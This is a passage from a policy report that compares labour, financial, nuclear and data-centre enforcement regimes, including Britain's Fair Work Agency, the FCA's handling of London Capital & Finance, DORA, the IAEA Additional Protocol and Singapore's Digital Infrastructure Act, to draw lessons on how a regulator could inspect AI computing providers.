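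Scotland offers a better test because the same authority licensed gangmasters there without police-style powers. Researchers could compare licensing cases in Scotland and England before and after 2017. If detection rose equally in both, extra staff would be a more likely cause than the new powers. The comparison would need to account for where the authority placed its new officers, and Scotland may have too few cases to support a firm conclusion.

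A legislature could make the question easier to answer by introducing the changes separately. It might fund technical inspectors in the first year, record what they find, and grant search powers in the second. This would leave the regulator weaker for a year, which may be an unacceptable risk if officials already suspect a serious breach. Otherwise, the delay seems reasonable, since new inspectors would spend much of that year learning how the industry works anyway.

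### One agency in place of three

The 2016 Act left two other bodies in charge of minimum wages and employment agencies, with a Director of Labour Market Enforcement to set a common strategy. Beels (2026), the last of three directors, describes the difficulties in *Director of Labour Market Enforcement Concluding Statement*. The director's office shrank from ten people in 2017 to six in 2023, before a small increase at the end. The timing of the yearly strategies did not fit the three bodies' planning cycles. Each body used its own systems to choose cases, and one did not always know which sector a worker was employed in. The director's office could describe the kinds of abuse in each industry but lacked the data to estimate how much there was.

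If a government plans to coordinate a data centre regulator, export-control officers and the police through a shared strategy, the coordinator needs at least the power to set a common data format, such as one way of identifying a company and its owners.

The government announced in December 2018 that it would propose a single enforcement body, and the Fair Work Agency opened on 7 April 2026. It took over the gangmasters authority, the employment agency inspectorate and the director's office, while the tax authority continues to enforce the minimum wage under contract until April 2027. The agency has over 150 staff, according to its website, and about 500 minimum wage staff are expected to join in 2027, according to its delivery plan (Fair Work Agency, 2026). Together, these figures account for the team of 650 in press reports.

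The agency has many of the powers that a compute regulator might want. It can require anyone it reasonably believes has relevant information to attend an interview and answer questions. Officers can enter business premises, inspect documents and get access to computers, but need a warrant to enter a home without consent. Obstructing an officer and supplying false documents are crimes. If a company withholds information during a visit because it wants to consult lawyers, the agency will not accept that reason unless the company explains why it needs them. Large cloud companies would probably strongly oppose such a rule.

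When a civil investigation becomes criminal, officers who have police-style powers can now switch to using them, as long as they use only one set of powers at a time. This appears to address the problem officers described in 2018. Dixon and colleagues still see a risk that officers will misuse civil inspections to collect criminal evidence, and that companies will bring court challenges.

The agency also has new powers under the Fraud Act, and ministers can add more labour laws to its remit by regulation. In its delivery plan, the agency promised to work out what evidence fraud cases require, which suggests that it could not fully use the fraud powers from the start. It can still obtain communications data only for modern slavery and gangmaster offences. A compute regulator could similarly have broad powers to ask questions but use the most intrusive methods only for a short list of serious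 offences.

The gangmasters authority had an independent board, but the new agency works under the business secretary's authority, and its board of employers, unions and civil society only advises. The police inspectorate, the police complaints body and the commissioner who oversees surveillance powers still provide outside checks. But a body that could search data centres would probably need more distance from ministers, given the risk of political abuse.

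### Penalties, warnings and the first months

The minimum wage rules offer a useful example of how a penalty works once an employer can also put things right early. An employer that the agency catches must repay the workers and pay a penalty of twice the underpayment, up to £20,000 per worker. Ignoring that cap and the chance of bad publicity, let $g$ be the underpayment and $p$ the chance of detection. The employer loses $3g$ if caught, so underpaying is unprofitable when

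$$p \times 3g > g, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Paying within 14 days halves the penalty and reduces the employer's total loss to $2g$, so the chance of detection must exceed one half to deter underpayment. The discount saves the agency time collecting money, but makes underpayment more attractive to an employer that knows it can pay promptly.

An employer that repays all the wages it owes before an investigation begins normally pays no penalty, even if it acts only after the agency has sent a general letter reminding companies of the rules. Young (2026), in *Fair Work Agency labour abuse inquiries rise 87 per cent*, reports that minimum wage officials have written to employers in several parts of England ahead of planned investigations. Similar letters encouraged Danish taxpayers to report more income. But if every investigation followed such a letter, an employer could underpay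 its staff until the letter came and then repay them without penalty, so the approach works best if some investigations begin without warning. A compute regulator that offers an amnesty should charge for it, because the profit from a secret rental may be much harder to identify and recover than unpaid wages.

The agency's chief executive, Lisa Pinney, told Young that it preferred to help businesses correct their mistakes but would act covertly when it had intelligence of serious breaches. Lorraine Laryea of the Recruitment and Employment Confederation, which represents recruitment agencies, warned that rogue operators are harder to find than minor errors. Her concern is reasonable, because inspectors looking for quick results could spend their time on wrong dates in a cloud company's customer register while an unlicensed cluster ran elsewhere.

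It is hard to tell from the first results which kind of employer the agency is reaching. It responded to 2,741 inquiries about labour abuse in "the first quarter of this year", up 87% on a year earlier. If that means January to March, the agency did not yet exist. Pinney attributes the inquiries to greater awareness, so they are evidence that passive regulation is working better. Young also describes a visit to a Scottish fruit farm after reports of rats and mice in workers' caravans, irregular pay and excessive hours. The owner has since made improvements.

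The UK government's *Strategic steer to the Fair Work Agency for the transitional year* (2026) sets the agency's budget at £60.1 million, 27% more than its predecessors' £47.4 million, but the money must also cover new work such as preparing to enforce holiday pay. Ministers asked the agency to keep its predecessors' performance measures during the first year, which should at least allow a before-and-after comparison. They also asked it to look for duplication between gangmaster licensing and the rules for employment agencies, so the future of the original licence is less certain than that of the investigative powers that followed it.

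### Choosing cases and stopping goods

The Wage and Hour Division of the US Department of Labor became much more active without a similar expansion of its legal powers. It enforces the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, the federal law on minimum wages, overtime and child labour. For decades it relied mostly on complaints, so it could miss workplaces where people were too frightened to complain.

The economist David Weil proposed an alternative called strategic enforcement. Officials would choose industries where violations were common but complaints were rare, and put pressure on the large companies that set prices and terms for smaller employers. Weil led the division from 2014 to 2017. By the end of that period, the division was starting about half of its investigations itself, up from roughly a quarter in the late 2000s. The number of investigators had also grown from around 700 to around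 1,000, mostly before he took charge. More staff made the change easier, but managers still had to decide not to spend all the extra time on complaints.

The division does have one unusually strong power, which dates from the 1938 law. Companies may not ship goods across state lines if workers made them in breach of the rules on pay or child labour. The department can ask a federal court to block shipment of these "hot goods", and companies often hold them back when it merely threatens to do so. In the 1990s, officials used this power to get clothing brands to monitor the workshops that sewed for them. The brands did not employ the workers, but the pressure worked because they needed the clothes in time for the season.

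A similar power over computing could stop a hyperscaler from using capacity bought from an unlicensed reseller. The hyperscaler would then have a reason to check its suppliers, even if the reseller was too small to care about a fine. The threat would work equally well against an innocent company, however. In 2012, the department stopped shipments of blueberries from farms in Oregon, and the owners signed settlements and paid before the fruit spoiled. A federal court later set the settlements aside because the growers had signed under duress. Computing time is also perishable. If 10,000 accelerators rent for $2 an hour each, stopping them costs $480,000 a day. A company in this position should get a hearing before a judge within days, and should not have to give up its right to appeal to get the machines running again.

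Recent Australian figures suggest that each investigation yields less as a regulator opens more of them. *Fair Work ramps up wage underpayment recovery blitz* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the national Fair Work Ombudsman increased its proactive investigations by 86% in 2025–26, to more than 2,680. The money recovered from them rose by only about 28%, from A$35.2 million to just over A$45 million, so the average recovery per investigation fell from about A$24,000 to about A$17,000. A few large cases could have distorted either year, and recovered wages do not measure deterrence. Still, the pattern resembles Gujarat's, where additional inspections mostly found minor violations. Proactive cases also produced only about a tenth of the A$450 million that the ombudsman recovered in total, so a regulator that turns to active investigation should keep accepting complaints and self-reports.

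### Licensing every labour supplier

The Australian state of Victoria avoided much of Britain's sector problem by licensing labour suppliers in every industry. Its Labour Hire Licensing Act of 2018 created the Labour Hire Authority, and suppliers have needed a licence since late 2019. They must pass a fit-and-proper test and report to the authority every year. A public register lists licence holders.

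Under the Act, a company can also face a penalty of more than A$500,000 for supplying workers without a licence or using an unlicensed supplier. A separate offence covers arrangements designed to avoid the law, which matters because a supplier can relabel its workers as subcontractors. A compute provider could try something similar by describing accelerator rentals as a joint research project.

Universal licensing takes up more staff time, since Victoria's authority deals with several thousand suppliers, compared with around 1,000 licensees in Britain. Most of Victoria's suppliers are probably of little concern, but staff still have to process their applications and read their annual reports. The British model leaves more time for investigations, but the regulator knows less about businesses outside the licensed sectors. A compute regulator could try to get both benefits by requiring every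 provider to register its name, owners and sites, and requiring full licences only for those above a certain size.

The client offence may be the easiest part of the Victorian model to copy. A client can check the public register in a few minutes, and an unlicensed supplier loses business even if no inspector has found it. The offence would work well against an accelerator cloud that sells openly to ordinary companies, but much less well against one whose customers want a provider that won't vet them, particularly if those customers are abroad and the regulator has no practical way to fine them.

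## How financial and nuclear inspectors gained reach beyond their first remit

Britain's gangmasters authority needed an Act of Parliament before it could investigate forced labour on a building site. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which licenses and supervises British financial firms, already had wide powers over its licensees' unlicensed business, and its best-known failure came from hardly using them. Bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors had a harder legal problem, because the supervisors needed evidence held by cloud companies with no banking licence, and the inspectors needed evidence from buildings that a government had never declared.

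### A licensed firm with an unlicensed business

London Capital & Finance (LCF) sold bonds to the public and claimed to lend the money to other businesses. It had held a consumer credit licence since 2012, and the FCA took over its regulation in April 2014, along with that of about 50,000 other consumer credit firms. Issuing these bonds was not a regulated activity, so LCF was a licensed firm whose main business was outside both its licence and the FCA's perimeter.

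The Treasury later directed the FCA to set up an independent investigation under Dame Elizabeth Gloster, a retired Court of Appeal judge. Gloster (2020), in *Report of the Independent Investigation into the Financial Conduct Authority's Regulation*, found that LCF barely did the work its licence covered. LCF's business plan put its revenue from regulated business in 2015 and 2016 at zero. But LCF advertised the licence, and many investors said they would not have bought the bonds without it. The FCA called this risk the "halo" that a firm's authorised status gives to its other activities.

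By December 2018 London Capital & Finance (LCF) had raised more than £237 million from 11,625 people. It collapsed the next month, and the administrators estimated in 2020 that investors might recover as little as 25% from its assets. The High Court ruled in 2024 that LCF had been a Ponzi scheme, as Ridley reported in *Failed London Capital & Finance was Ponzi scheme, High Court rules*. Dagens PS' *Åtta åtalade i finanshärva* reports that the Serious Fraud Office has charged eight people, nearly eight years after the collapse.

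The FCA received many warnings about London Capital & Finance (LCF). King's *IFA frustrated over FCA's silence after LC&F warning* describes a letter that a financial adviser sent the regulator in 2015. One member of the public rang at least 15 times between July 2016 and February 2018 with detailed concerns. Comsure's *London Capital & Finance scandal* (2020) reports that an anonymous letter in January 2017 alleged that LCF was lending investors' money to companies its leading figures controlled. The official then reviewing LCF's application for wider permissions did not pursue the letter, and regarded fraud as "principally a matter for the police". When another caller made serious allegations in July 2018, a supervisor noted that they concerned unregulated activities and were "within risk tolerance". Some of the FCA's call handlers reassured people that LCF's bonds were reputable because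 the FCA had authorised the firm.

### Powers the FCA had and did not use

Lack of legal power explains only a small part of this. The FCA could demand documents from LCF, appoint investigators to examine its business, ban a misleading advertisement, freeze its assets and cancel its permissions. It also had to be satisfied that the firm as a whole was "fit and proper". That test covered whether criminals could use the firm, so fraud in the bond business was relevant to the licence even though the bonds themselves were not.

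The FCA's senior managers knew that supervisors could look beyond the perimeter where this served the agency's objectives, as a January 2013 paper for its executive committee had stated. But this message did not reach the staff who dealt with LCF, and Gloster found no sign that they held back because they thought the law stopped them. Gloster held the chief executive and the executive committee responsible.

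The law did have some gaps. LCF's sales rose sharply after November 2017, when the tax authority approved it to offer tax-free savings accounts. LCF's bonds did not qualify for these accounts, but neither the FCA nor the tax authority was clearly responsible for checking. Gloster blamed neither agency for this gap and recommended that the Treasury close it.

A bigger problem was that the FCA dealt with each warning separately. Its advertising team raised concerns with LCF six times, according to the FCA's *London Capital & Finance Investigation*, without referring the firm to supervisors or enforcement staff for a wider review. A simple calculation illustrates what this can cost. Suppose that 1% of similar firms are fraudulent, and that each of three warning signs is five times as common among fraudulent firms as among honest ones. One sign raises the probability of fraud from 1% to about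 5%, which may not justify an investigation. If the signs are independent, all three together raise the odds to

$$\frac{1}{99} \times 5^3 \approx 1.26$$

or a probability of about 56%. In practice warning signs tend to occur together for innocent reasons too, so the true figure would be lower, but still far above 5%. At a data centre, the signs might be a late capacity return, an unexplained rise in power use and a complaint from a former employee. If these go to three different teams, each may reasonably decide to do nothing.

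The FCA's main defence was that it had limited staff and had to set priorities. One of its executives said nobody would expect it to analyse the food sales of a supermarket that also held financial permissions, but he conceded that LCF's unregulated business was much closer to its regulated work. How closely an activity relates to the regulated work is also a useful test for compute providers. False capacity figures given to a lender would meet it, while a planning dispute over a provider's offices probably would not.

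Gloster replied that LCF was an extreme case, and that reading a firm's accounts after an allegation of fraud takes few resources. This is persuasive for LCF, but Gloster did not review the FCA's priorities as a whole, and the report does not establish how many other firms triggered similar warnings and turned out to be honest. Without that number, it is hard to know how many extra investigators a consistent policy would require.

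In October 2018 an intelligence officer found a mention of LCF in a report about another firm. His team passed its concerns to supervisors on 18 October, and the FCA made an unannounced visit on 10 December. LCF had said it was taking in £10 million to £15 million a month, so it may have taken in another £17 million to £26 million during the 53-day delay. Gloster accepted that planning the visit and a concern about firearms explained some of the delay, but not all.

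### What changed, and the firms with no licence

The FCA accepted all nine recommendations addressed to it. Supervisors must now consider a firm's whole business, and call handlers must pass on allegations of fraud, even about unregulated activities. The FCA's response also covers a ban on marketing such bonds to ordinary investors and a joint taskforce of supervisors and enforcement staff. In 2021 Parliament gave the FCA a quicker way to cancel permissions that a firm does not use, which would have been a reason to look at LCF's licence early. The UK government also consulted that year on bringing the issuing of these bonds under FCA regulation, according to its *Independent investigation into the failure of London Capital and Finance*.

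The FCA's *Independent investigation into London Capital & Finance* reports that this work ended in June 2022. An agency's own account of its reforms is weak evidence that it would catch another case like LCF. Better evidence would be how often supervisors now open a case over a firm's unregulated business, and how long they take to act.

The FCA has different powers against firms that do regulated work without permission, which is a crime under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 with a maximum sentence of two years. If the FCA suspects this crime, it can appoint investigators, who may question anyone likely to have relevant information, including people outside the firm. The investigators can join the police in a search if a magistrate issues a warrant. The FCA can also prosecute, ask a court to stop the business and order it to repay its customers, and publish the firm's name on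 a warning list.

Issuing bonds like those of London Capital & Finance (LCF) was not a regulated activity, so a company could have done it without a licence, although separate rules limited how it could advertise them. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had more control over LCF's bonds because LCF held a licence, but FCA staff acted as if the opposite were true. A data centre law could create the same kind of control by requiring each licensee to be fit and proper across its whole business. The law would need a published test of which conduct is relevant, because officials could otherwise use the requirement to punish a provider for almost anything.

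### Following a bank's data to its supplier

Banks have moved much of their computing to companies that hold no banking licence. These suppliers fall under (c), third parties that hold evidence or may contribute to a breach.

Congress passed the Bank Service Company Act in 1962, when US banks were beginning to pay other companies to sort cheques and keep accounts. The Act lets federal examiners inspect such work as though the bank were doing it on its own premises. Banks must also notify their regulator of a new service contract within 30 days. The Act covers bookkeeping, statistical "or similar functions", a definition broad enough to include cloud computing decades later.

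According to the Wall Street Journal, examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond visited an Amazon site in Virginia in April 2019. Amazon staff escorted them and let them read some documents on company laptops, but not take any away. A legal right to examine a supplier may therefore be less useful in practice than the same right over a bank, because a bank depends on its regulator's goodwill.

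The supervisor of American credit unions had a similar power over suppliers while the industry prepared for the year 2000 computer problem, but that power expired at the end of 2001. Since then, suppliers have been able to refuse an examination or ignore the resulting recommendations. Comparing security failures at suppliers under the two supervisors could help show what the power achieves, although credit unions also tend to be smaller and use different suppliers.

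### DORA, step by step

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, goes further by putting some suppliers under direct supervision. Three EU agencies, for banking, insurance and securities markets, share this work.

1. **Designation.** Banks and other financial firms keep registers of their technology contracts. The agencies collect these registers and assess how much harm a supplier's failure would do, how important its financial customers are, whether they use it for critical functions and how easily they could replace it. The supplier then has six weeks to respond.
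2. **Lead overseer.** One of the three agencies takes charge of each designated supplier. It is the agency whose sector has the largest share of assets among that supplier's financial customers.
3. **Requests.** The lead overseer can ask for information or issue a binding decision that demands it.
4. **Investigations.** Its staff can examine and copy records, summon the company's representatives to explain them and interview anyone who consents.
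5. **Inspections in the EU.** Inspectors can enter business premises and seal rooms or records. They normally give notice, but need not do so in an emergency or if notice would defeat the purpose of the visit.
6. **Inspections outside the EU.** These are possible only if work within the EU is not enough and the site serves EU financial firms. The supplier must consent, and the country's authorities must have had official notice and raised no objection.
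7. **Recommendations.** The supplier has 60 days to say that it will follow a recommendation or explain why it will not.
8. **Daily penalties.** A supplier that withholds information or obstructs an inspection can face a penalty for each day it continues, after at least 30 days' notice.

The penalty can reach 1% of average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. If $T$ is the supplier's annual turnover, the most it can pay is about

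$$0.01 \times \frac{T}{365} \times 182 \approx 0.005\,T$$

A company with €100 billion in turnover would pay up to €2.7 million a day and about €500 million in total. That is a strong incentive to hand over ordinary records, but it may not be enough if the records would expose something that would cost the company more than half a percent of its annual turnover.

DORA sets no fine for ignoring a recommendation, but the lead overseer can publicise the refusal, and national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. Such an order puts pressure on the supplier through its customers, much as the American "hot goods" rule does with clothing brands. It also hurts the banks, which may have no alternative, since suppliers are designated partly because they are hard to replace.

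The agencies published their first list of 19 suppliers on 18 November 2025. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, and PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third-party providers* adds Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom. The list also includes IBM and the co-location companies Equinix and InterXion. Specialist accelerator clouds such as CoreWeave are absent, which fits the criteria, since few banks would stop working if CoreWeave failed. An AI oversight body that designated suppliers by how much accelerator capacity they control would produce a rather different list.

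How the agencies found these companies may be the most useful part for AI oversight. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the agencies began with the registers that financial firms keep. The suppliers therefore did not control the evidence that led to their designation. A government could similarly require large AI developers to list every company they rent computing power from, and check the lists against its register of licensed providers.

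DORA oversight has not yet produced a comparable public record of findings. The designations show that a regulator can supervise hyperscalers without licensing them, but not that their services have become safer. DORA's purpose is also narrow. An overseer can ask about a cloud company's security and backup arrangements to judge whether it could survive a cyberattack, but DORA does not make the overseer responsible for a customer's AI training. Separate EU cybersecurity law also covers cloud companies.

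### Britain's slower designations

Britain passed its own law on critical third parties in 2023. The rules took effect in January 2025 but bound no company for the first 18 months. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* notes that they bind a company only after formal designation.

The Treasury decides whom to designate, usually after a recommendation from the financial regulators. In its 2024 policy paper, it expected each decision to take around six months. Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties* describes this as more flexible than the EU's fixed deadlines, with more time for companies to make their case. That flexibility helps companies with good objections as well as those that only want to delay.

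Early in 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the government to designate AI and cloud providers, according to Financial Institutions News (2026). The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026, and more may follow. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* lists four companies, the local or regional arms of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

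The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA jointly oversee critical suppliers to UK financial firms. The regulators can demand information, appoint investigators and direct a company to act. They can also censure it publicly or bar it from supplying financial firms, but they cannot legally fine it. This leaves a large gap between public censure, which may not worry a hyperscaler, and a ban, which could disrupt many of the country's banks. The regime is too new to have a track record.

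### Buildings that nobody declared

Countries without nuclear weapons that join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. Under the standard agreement, the state declares its material, and inspectors compare the declaration with the material and records at the declared sites. An oversight body that counted accelerators only at licensed data centres would work similarly.

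Iraq had such an agreement. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme that had gone virtually undetected during annual visits to declared facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, a research complex that inspectors had been visiting, but Iraq chose which parts of the site they saw, and they had no routine right to enter the buildings where the work was done.

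The IAEA already had a power that could have helped, because the standard agreement lets it request a special inspection of additional locations if it considers a state's information inadequate. But the state has to agree to the access, and a dispute can go to the IAEA's governing board. The agency has hardly ever made such a request, since doing so comes close to accusing the state. Romania invited a special inspection in 1992. North Korea refused one in 1993, when the IAEA asked to see two sites that it suspected held nuclear waste, and the board referred the matter to the United Nations Security Council. After that, inspectors still got few answers from North Korea about its past production.

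The IAEA strengthened its inspections in two stages, first with measures it could introduce under existing agreements and then with measures that required new legal authority. In May 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a template for an extra agreement with each state. The aim was to detect undeclared activities as well as check declared ones.

The protocol widens what states must declare to cover every part of their nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, including research that uses no nuclear material. They must also report the manufacture and export of specialised equipment. To hide a plant, a state then has to keep it out of several sets of records, some of them in other countries, because an exporter may declare equipment that the buyer never reported. The chip registry that researchers have proposed would work similarly.

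Deadlines make omissions easier to spot. *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2021), a guide from the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), lists a 180-day deadline for a state's first declaration, followed by annual updates by 15 May and quarterly reports on exports. A state with nothing to report must still say so. The same rule would suit data centres' reports on their capacity, because a missing form is easier to excuse as an oversight than a false signed statement that nothing changed.

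### Two hours' notice

Inspectors follow up these declarations through complementary access, which lets them visit places beyond the usual inspection points. These visits can check that a site has no undeclared nuclear material, or resolve a question or inconsistency in the state's information. Inspectors can also take environmental samples outside declared locations, including wall swabs, which can pick up uranium particles that survive years of cleaning.

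Inspectors must usually give at least 24 hours' notice. This falls to two hours if they are already visiting a nuclear site and want to see a different building there, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021). The shorter notice directly addresses the problem at Tuwaitha. The protocol also forbids the IAEA to check everything "mechanistically or systematically", which limits the burden on states but rules out a routine search of every building.

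How much notice inspectors should give a data centre depends on what evidence could disappear in that time. A company could hardly remove 10,000 accelerators in two hours, so two hours' notice would be enough for a hardware count. But it could stop a training run or delete its logs within minutes, so an inspector who wants to see what is running would need to arrive without notice or already have an independent copy of the usage records. Computing also leaves no trace quite like uranium particles, although electricity records can preserve some evidence of how heavily a hall was used.

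The protocol also protects the state, which can arrange "managed access", for example by covering sensitive equipment while still letting inspectors settle their question. The IAEA must normally let the state explain an inconsistency first, protect its confidential information and report the results back to it. Inspectors at a data centre could likewise count the chips and read the power meters while the provider covered screens showing customer data.

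### What still needs a state's consent

No state has to sign the Additional Protocol, but it is binding once in force. It was in force in 141 states at the end of March 2023, according to an IAEA fact sheet. Inspectors' access can also depend heavily on a state's continuing cooperation. Iran applied the protocol provisionally from 2016 but stopped in February 2021, after which inspectors lost this route to undeclared locations.

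Consent also affects individual visits. In the United States, *22 USC 8122* allows complementary access only after the government gives the site's owner or operator written notice. If a state refuses a visit it has promised to allow, the IAEA can report the refusal to the Security Council, where governments may disagree about what to do. A national regulator of data centres, by contrast, can ask a court for a warrant. An international body that inspected data centres, as some proposals envisage, would face the same limits as the IAEA.

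The best evidence that the protocol works is probably from South Korea. After it came into force there in 2004, the government disclosed that scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers four years earlier, and said they had acted without its knowledge. The wider declaration seems to have revealed an activity that ordinary inspections had missed, but South Korea was prepared to cooperate. Inspectors also need tips, even when they have good access. In 2002, an opposition group made Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz public.

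The absence of known new secret programmes is a poor measure of the protocol's effect, because states with something to hide are less likely to sign and an undetected programme would not appear in the figures. A voluntary register of data centres would have the same selection bias, since the companies that joined would mostly be those with the least to fear from an inspection.

### Triggers, costs and results

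The three histories differ in how legislators and regulators came to extend their reach, and in how much evidence there is of success.

| | Unregulated business at LCF (b) | Cloud suppliers under DORA and the British regime (c) | Undeclared nuclear sites (a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | The firm's collapse and an independent inquiry | Dependence on a few suppliers that banks could not easily replace | Discovery of Iraq's secret programme |
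| **Main change** | Fuller use of existing powers, plus a marketing ban | Direct oversight of designated suppliers | Wider declarations and access to more places |
| **Time to take effect** | About three and a half years from collapse to completed reforms | About five years from DORA's proposal to its first designations | About six years from discovery to the model protocol |
| **Main cost** | More staff time on warnings about unregulated business | Oversight fees and compliance work for suppliers | Intrusion on states and companies, and more work for inspectors |
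| **Documented results** | Reforms completed, effect on fraud unclear | Designations only | Some disclosures, but no good measure of what it missed |

The costs are difficult to compare because different people pay them. Under DORA, designated suppliers pay for their own oversight, so widening its scope need not take money from bank supervision. The FCA had no such separate group to bill for its reforms. But inaction was also expensive, as the government's compensation scheme for LCF's investors paid out £115 million, covering 80% of their losses up to £68,000 each.

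Wider reach may save the IAEA some routine work, because it can inspect a state's declared sites less often once it is satisfied that the state has no undeclared material. This partly answers the concern that a regulator with more places to cover will inspect each one too rarely to deter a breach, but only where the regulator has good information about the whole country. An oversight body could safely visit a licensed data centre less often if chip sales, electricity records and customer lists were all consistent with each other, but not merely because the last few visits had gone well.

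All three changes were slow. A five-year wait between proposal and designation matters more for AI computing than for banking, where the same few cloud companies still dominate at the end of the wait. In AI computing, a provider founded after the law was drafted could be among the largest by the time the law applied. The American law of 1962 avoided this problem by covering a type of service, so it could take effect without a list of companies. A law on AI computing could do the same for its basic powers to demand information and inspect, and require designation only for the heavier duties.

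## What cloud and data centre laws now allow regulators to do

Singapore's Digital Infrastructure Act, which Parliament passed on 7 October 2026, applies to data centres and cloud services above a set size, so the regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), does not have to designate companies one by one. Its new powers include interviews, searches and orders to hand over passwords. However, the law is meant to keep services running and save energy, so it leaves gaps where an overseer of AI computing would most want to act.

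European and British laws on cloud security have similar gaps. The EU's AI Act covers model developers but not the companies that rent computers to them.

### A law that began with an outage

In October 2023 an Equinix data centre in Singapore failed for four hours and disrupted digital banking. The Business Times' *Singapore to tackle resilience, security risks with new law* reports that a contractor made a mistake during a planned upgrade, and some halls overheated. Because no hacker was involved, the ministry concluded that it needed a law that went beyond the Cybersecurity Act.

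Every MP supported the bill, according to The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules*. Nineteen of them spoke, and their questions were mostly about competitiveness, older buildings, energy and jobs. The Business Times' *Singapore tables Digital Infrastructure Bill following industry feedback, pledges to streamline implementation* describes the 25 responses to the government's public consultation as mainly about how licensing would work. Search powers do not seem to have been the main concern in Parliament or the consultation. A legislature may grant strong powers fairly readily when the purpose is familiar, such as keeping banks online, but a law to inspect AI training would probably meet more resistance.

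IMDA cannot use the powers until the law takes effect, on a date the minister chooses. In September the government expected this to happen in 2027, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *大型数码基础设施拟纳入执照监管 提高安全韧性*, and planned to publish the detailed requirements that year. Existing operators then have six months to apply for a licence and may continue to operate while IMDA decides. CNA's *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability* describes the law as passed. The thresholds and main penalty it gives match those in the bill that the government introduced on 8 September, although Parliament may have changed smaller details.

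### Two licences and who escapes them

The sustainability licence covers data centres designed to supply at least 3 megawatts to their computing equipment, which CNA compares to the power demand of a large suburban shopping mall. The resilience licence covers data centres of at least 10 megawatts that serve outside customers. It also covers cloud companies whose revenue from users in Singapore averaged at least S$100 million (US$78 million) a year over the previous three years. Only revenue from renting out machines, or platforms on which customers run their own software, counts towards that figure. A large commercial data centre needs both licences. Lianhe Zaobao reports that two thirds of Singapore's roughly 70 data centres fall under at least one of them.

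Three megawatts is a fairly low threshold for AI. If each Nvidia H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, a site of that size can run

$$\frac{3{,}000}{1.4} \approx 2{,}100$$

of them. At 34% utilisation, these chips would need about 160 days to perform $10^{25}$ operations, the amount above which the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. A site slightly under 3 megawatts could do almost the same without any licence, and newer chips would do it faster.

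The definitions in the Parliament of Singapore's bill also leave out some of the companies an AI overseer would care about most. A company does not need a resilience licence for a data centre that only it uses, so a developer could train models in its own 100-megawatt data centre with only a sustainability licence. Universities need neither licence for data centres of any size that are dedicated to research.

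An accelerator cloud provider might need no licence if it rents a data hall in Singapore and sells only to laboratories abroad. It would have no revenue from users there, and the landlord probably operates the building. The landlord would then hold the licences, even though the cloud provider knows the customers.

### Questions a company may refuse to answer

The bill gives IMDA authorised officers, who check whether companies comply, and investigation officers, who look into offences and have more intrusive powers.

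| Sections | Power | Whom it reaches | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 and 34 | Written questions about a service or site | A company that may need a licence | Reason to believe that it may be large enough |
| 17 and 38 | Directions, including an audit by an auditor IMDA appoints | Licensees | A link to the licence's requirements or administration |
| 18 | Emergency measures | Any person or organisation | A minister's certificate of a serious and imminent threat |
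| 47 | Demands for documents and explanations | Licensees and their current or former staff | A need to check compliance |
| 48 | Entry, inspection and questions on site | Premises a licensee occupies | Consent or a magistrate's warrant |
| 49 | Demands for documents, and interviews | Anyone who appears to have relevant information | A suspected offence under this law |
| 50 | Search, access to computers and password orders | Any premises | A warrant, and evidence that someone has withheld documents or would destroy them |

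An officer who suspects that a cloud company needs a licence can ask about its size under section 14, but the company may withhold information that a contract requires it to keep confidential. Data centre operators may do the same under section 34. A licensee that receives a demand under section 47 cannot withhold information on that ground, and it does not breach the contract if it complies carefully and in good faith.

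This difference could matter a lot, because cloud contracts commonly promise confidentiality. It seems odd to give the better excuse to the company that may be avoiding the law. The excuse reasonably spares a company below the threshold from having to break promises to its customers to prove that it is small. But a company can usually establish its size from its own accounts and electrical plans without naming any customers, so the excuse could safely be narrower.

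Section 49 offers a partial way around it. Operating without a licence is an offence, and an investigation officer who suspects an offence can demand documents from the operator, its landlord, its chip supplier or the electricity company. Section 49 has no exception for contracts, but it also has no penalty of its own for ignoring a written demand, so the officer would need a search warrant or might have to prosecute for obstruction.

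### Entry, passwords and what inspectors may pass on

Section 48 lets IMDA make routine visits. If a company refuses entry, a magistrate can issue a warrant when the visit is necessary to check compliance, even if nobody suspects a breach. Once inside, officers can take measurements, operate equipment and question anyone there. However, the section covers only premises that a licensee occupies. In a co-location building, the tenant may be the legal occupier of the hall where the accelerators are, so officers might have the right to inspect the generators but not the chips.

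An investigation officer with a warrant under section 50 can also search the tenant's hall. The officer can use reasonable force, copy data and order anyone who probably knows a password to provide it. A warrant lasts a month. The power is mainly for getting evidence from documents and computers, and section 50 does not expressly authorise removing accelerators.

The bill does not stop IMDA from appointing the same employee to both roles. This may help it avoid some of the delays Britain's gangmasters authority had in switching powers. However, IMDA's officers would still need a new warrant to move from an inspection to a search for evidence of a crime.

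The rules on sharing information are stricter. An officer may tell the police about a crime that falls under Singapore's Computer Misuse Act. To report most other crimes, including chip smuggling, the officer needs a court order, the consent of the person concerned or permission under some other law. This protects trade secrets, but it makes the inspections less useful against (d), offences under other laws. But the emergency section lets people who receive information report any crime to the authorities.

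### Penalties, and appeals to a minister

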